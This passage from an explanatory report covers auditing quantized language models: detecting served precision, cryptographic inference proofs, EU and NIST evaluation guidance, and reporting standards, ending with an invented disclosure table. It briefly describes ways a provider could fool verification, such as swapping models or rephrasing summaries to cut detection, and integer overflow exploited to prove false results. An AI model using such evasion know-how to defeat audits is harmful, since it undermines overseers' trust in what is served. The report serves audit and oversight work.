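| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.3–99.1% | 98.1–100% | 0.985 |

The poor results for Qwen2.5-1.5B apply to single summaries. If a service always ran the model's 8-bit version, 1,000 programming summaries would produce about 36 flags, compared with the 10 expected from false alarms alone. An auditor with many summaries could therefore detect the 8-bit version, provided that the 1% false-alarm rate also holds for the auditor's own prompts.

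Zhang and colleagues can train the add-on to respond differently to 16-bit and quantized weights, so the good results don't show that quantization normally leaves such a visible trace. The provider could also write the summary with the advertised model and the answer with a cheaper one. In tests with swapped models, rewriting the summaries through another language cut detection to 79% on average. The method identifies a model only by its family and size, so an auditor has to ask for the separate precision test to learn the precision.

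### Proofs and the integer version they cover

A cryptographic proof can establish more firmly which version is being served. The provider publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that binds it to specific weights, and later sends a reply with a proof that those weights produced it. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes proof of the running version as technically tractable and notes that auditors could use it to tell whether their results still apply.

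Anthropic and outside collaborators released a prototype called FlashProve in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), they tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 seconds without the weights. Producing the proofs took 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally.

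The proof covers an unusual version of Maverick. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), the weights come from a 4-bit copy that a third party published, the arithmetic uses only integers, the model makes no random draws, and the context can't exceed 1,024 tokens. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point software matched the integer version's top choice at every token. This is expected, since Solberg reports that the integer and 16-bit versions prefer different tokens at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another. Even at 6.8%, a 100-token reply would match less than 0.1% of the time, assuming independent flips.

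Solberg's own system, Sable, shows in more detail why this happens. A proof needs a function with exactly one correct result, but the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions. Sable therefore replaces the model with a function that uses only integers and fixes every rounding step. Its arithmetic also has an upper limit of about 2.1 billion. Larger numbers would wrap around to the start of the range, and a dishonest provider could exploit that to prove a false result. To stay below the limit, Sable multiplies 8-bit numbers and looks up functions such as the exponential in tables.

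Solberg compared this integer version of Qwen2.5-32B with the 16-bit model and two ordinary 8-bit copies:

| Version | Same next token as 16-bit model | Rise in perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | | | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| FP8 | 95.5% | 0.7% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| 8-bit integer (SmoothQuant) | 93.9% | 1.6% | 83.2% | 88.2% |
| Sable's integer version | 86.3% | 8.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |

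The integer version of Qwen3-32B ranked a different token first at 17.6% of positions. Chen, Beyer and colleagues found a rate of only 8.3% to 12.7% for a 4-bit copy of the same model, though on different texts. The integer version also opened more of its GSM8K answers in a step-by-step style (527 of 1,319, compared with 92 for the 16-bit model), and its score fell by 1.7 points.

Storing the attention queries and keys in 12 bits instead of 8 would remove about a third of the perplexity gap for Qwen2.5-32B, but Solberg estimates that it would increase proving time by 30% to 68%.

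Sable's proof doesn't involve the 16-bit weights, so a valid proof shows that the provider ran the integer version, and an audit of the 16-bit model doesn't automatically apply to that version. The auditor has to recompute the commitment from the public weights and the published conversion program, then compare the integer version with the 16-bit model, as with any other compressed copy. Auditing the integer version directly would be simpler. The integer version generates text about as fast as an FP8 copy when serving one user, so a provider could realistically offer it.

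Sable isn't ready for closed models, because about 19,000 proofs would reveal enough to reconstruct all the weights. For an open model, the auditor doesn't need a proof of every reply. If a provider used another version for 1% of replies, proofs of 300 randomly chosen replies would catch it with 95% probability. At Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, those proofs would cost about $19.

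### What the EU Code and evaluation guidance ask for

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) helps developers show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Under its safety chapter, which applies to models that pose systemic risk, signatories agree that a risk assessment should consider the software around a model and the computing resources available when it runs, because these can affect how well safeguards work. Quantization fits this description, but the passage doesn't mention it.

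The Code also requires lighter evaluations at chosen points in a model's life. Its examples include points based on training compute, inference compute and user access, but not a change of numerical precision, though a developer could choose to use such a change as a trigger. For full assessments, the Code lets developers reuse earlier parts that are "still appropriate", but it does not specify what evidence would show that a 16-bit assessment is still appropriate for a 4-bit copy.

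A related exemption covers models that are "similarly safe" to one that already complies. According to the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, these models don't need independent external evaluation, and whether a model qualifies depends partly on comparable benchmark performance. *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that their developers don't have to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports. Benchmark scores would be weak support for exempting a compressed copy, since nine of the copies Kadadekar tested kept their quality scores but refused less often.

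Guidance for evaluators points towards testing the served version. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST announced a draft document on automated benchmark tests, AI 800-2, and asked for comments until 31 March 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government evaluators from nine countries and the EU, built on that draft in *Best Practice* (2026). *Best Practice* advises evaluators to reproduce the conditions of practical use as far as they can, and to keep scoring identical across the models they compare. Settings for generating answers may differ if the aim is to find the most a model can do.

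An auditor can apply these principles directly to numerical precision, although they don't mention it. If the audit is about a service, the served precision is one of the conditions of use. If it is about the upper limit of a model's abilities, a copy that loses 12 points in mathematics is the wrong version to test. Whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice is an open research question, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its document doesn't cover refusal tests, tests of how a model tends to behave, or most questions specific to agents. In each of these areas, some compressed copies differ greatly from their originals.

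### Two proposals for better reporting

Singh proposes a reporting standard for anyone who describes a compressed model as equivalent to its original:

1. Declare an equivalence margin.
2. Run a paired equivalence test at that margin.
3. Report the share of item flips beside the net change.
4. Compare the number of questions used with the number required.
5. Release the result for every question.

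Singh applies this to the GPTQ and AWQ copies of Qwen2.5-7B. An ordinary report would give only their GSM8K scores, 74.28% and 73.70%. Without any new experiment, a report under the standard adds that 9.12% of answers changed from right to wrong and 8.54% from wrong to right, and that the test had little more than a third of the questions it needed for a margin of 2 points. It also gives a 95% interval for the difference, from −2.24 to +1.34 points. Rescaled to the 90% interval used in an equivalence test, the lower end is close to −2, so it is unclear whether the copies are equivalent within 2 points.

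The standard works best for questions with right and wrong answers. For graded answers, such as a frustration score from 0 to 10, the auditor has to measure how much the score differences vary, and Singh's tables of required questions don't apply. The auditor also has to report what the five lines leave out, especially the exact file and software and which findings came only from the copy.

Ferrara makes three policy recommendations: evaluations should record the precision and configuration of the tested version, compressed versions should be retested for bias in open-ended answers, and any test suite used for certification should include long answers in several languages. Ferrara notes that rules such as the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 increasingly rely on evaluations, and warns that a certificate without a stated precision may describe a version that nobody uses.

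The first recommendation takes little effort to follow and doesn't depend on Ferrara's bias experiment, which lacked a 16-bit comparison. The main reason for the second and third is that short tests can't measure long answers. Ferrara also opposes requiring one particular remedy, because a remedy that works for one model may fail for another.

Ferrara writes that precision labels understate compression by a factor of 3 to 14. This range may describe how much smaller the tested copies are than a 16-bit model, rather than an error in their labels. The most and least precise copies in the main experiment had 5.2 and 1.1 bits per weight, and dividing 16 by these numbers gives 3.1 and 14.5. Reporting the average number of bits per weight would avoid the ambiguity.

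### Which versions to retest

For small models, auditors can afford to test every format. At the rate Kadadekar paid for a rented GPU, his whole safety evaluation would cost about $27.

Auditors of large models can save money by auditing one version in full and running short tests on the others. Suppose a provider offers 12 combinations of weight and cache formats, a full audit takes 100 hours on a server that costs $24 an hour, and a paired refusal test takes two hours. Auditing every version in full would cost $28,800. One full audit and short tests of the other 11 versions would cost about $2,900, before any human labelling. The auditor could then do further tests on versions whose answers changed. However, the short test detects only the kinds of change it measures, so it should include some long answers and agent tasks if the auditor makes claims about them in the full audit.

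Testing a random sample of versions saves money but can miss the bad ones. A random pick of three of Kadadekar's 45 compressed copies would have had a 50% chance of missing all nine dangerous ones. Picking three of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies at random would have reduced that chance to 2.4%. That choice relies on hindsight, and the change of software may have caused some of those losses, but it shows the value of sampling where earlier studies found problems. The sample should also include the most widely used version.

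Grouping formats by bit width is risky because formats with the same width can behave differently. Most 8-bit copies refuse about as often as their originals, so testing one may be enough for a rough claim about the average. But Qwen2.5-7B lost about four times as many refusals with one 8-bit cache format as with another. At 4 bits, HQQ strengthened the preference for pandas that Masud and Shefa studied, while NF4 weakened it. An auditor can group two services without further testing only if they use the same weight file, serving software, cache format and prompt template. Even then, differences in hardware and batching will change some individual answers.

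### A disclosure statement for a 4-bit audit

The following statement describes an invented audit of a model with 70 billion weights. It combines Singh's five lines with the details that determine whether each finding transfers.

| Subject | Statement |
|---|---|
| Reference model | Example-70B, the developer's 16-bit release of 3 March 2026. The appendix gives the checksums of the weight files. |
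| Version tested | A 4-bit AWQ copy from an outside publisher, with groups of 128 weights and an average of 4.5 bits per weight. The embeddings and output layer stay at 16 bits. The publisher used 128 passages of web text as calibration data. The appendix gives the checksums. |
| Reason | The auditors had one 80 GB GPU. They rented a larger server for one day to run the reference model. |
| Settings | Both versions ran in the same release of vLLM on the same type of GPU, with 16-bit activations and a 16-bit cache. They received identical token numbers, one request at a time, at temperature 0 with a limit of 1,024 tokens. |
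| Refusals | Before testing, the auditors set a margin of 2 points. On 1,100 harmful requests, the reference model refused 91.9% and the copy 91.1%. The difference is −0.8 points, with a 90% interval from −1.9 to +0.3, so the rates are equivalent within the margin. The test required 1,071 requests. |
| Item flips | The copy answered 32 requests that the reference model refused, and refused 23 that the reference model answered. On different GPUs, the reference model changed its own outcome on 14. |
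| Attacks | The auditors found 40 successful attack prompts on the copy. Of these, 31 also worked on the reference model. The auditors make no claim that it resists other attacks. |
| Findings from the copy alone | The auditors ran the agent tasks and the tests with long documents only on the copy. Those results describe the copy. |
| Public service | The provider did not disclose the precision it uses. The auditors did not test the service. |
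| Data | The auditors published both versions' outcomes on every request. Researchers can apply to see the harmful answers. |

The refusal result passed narrowly. One more lost refusal would have pushed the interval beyond −2 points, and the test would have failed. Readers can work this out only because the statement gives the number of flips in each direction.

If the developer released the model at 4-bit precision, the first row should name that release. An auditor who ran that release unchanged needs no paired comparison, but should still report the cache format and software because the provider may use different ones.
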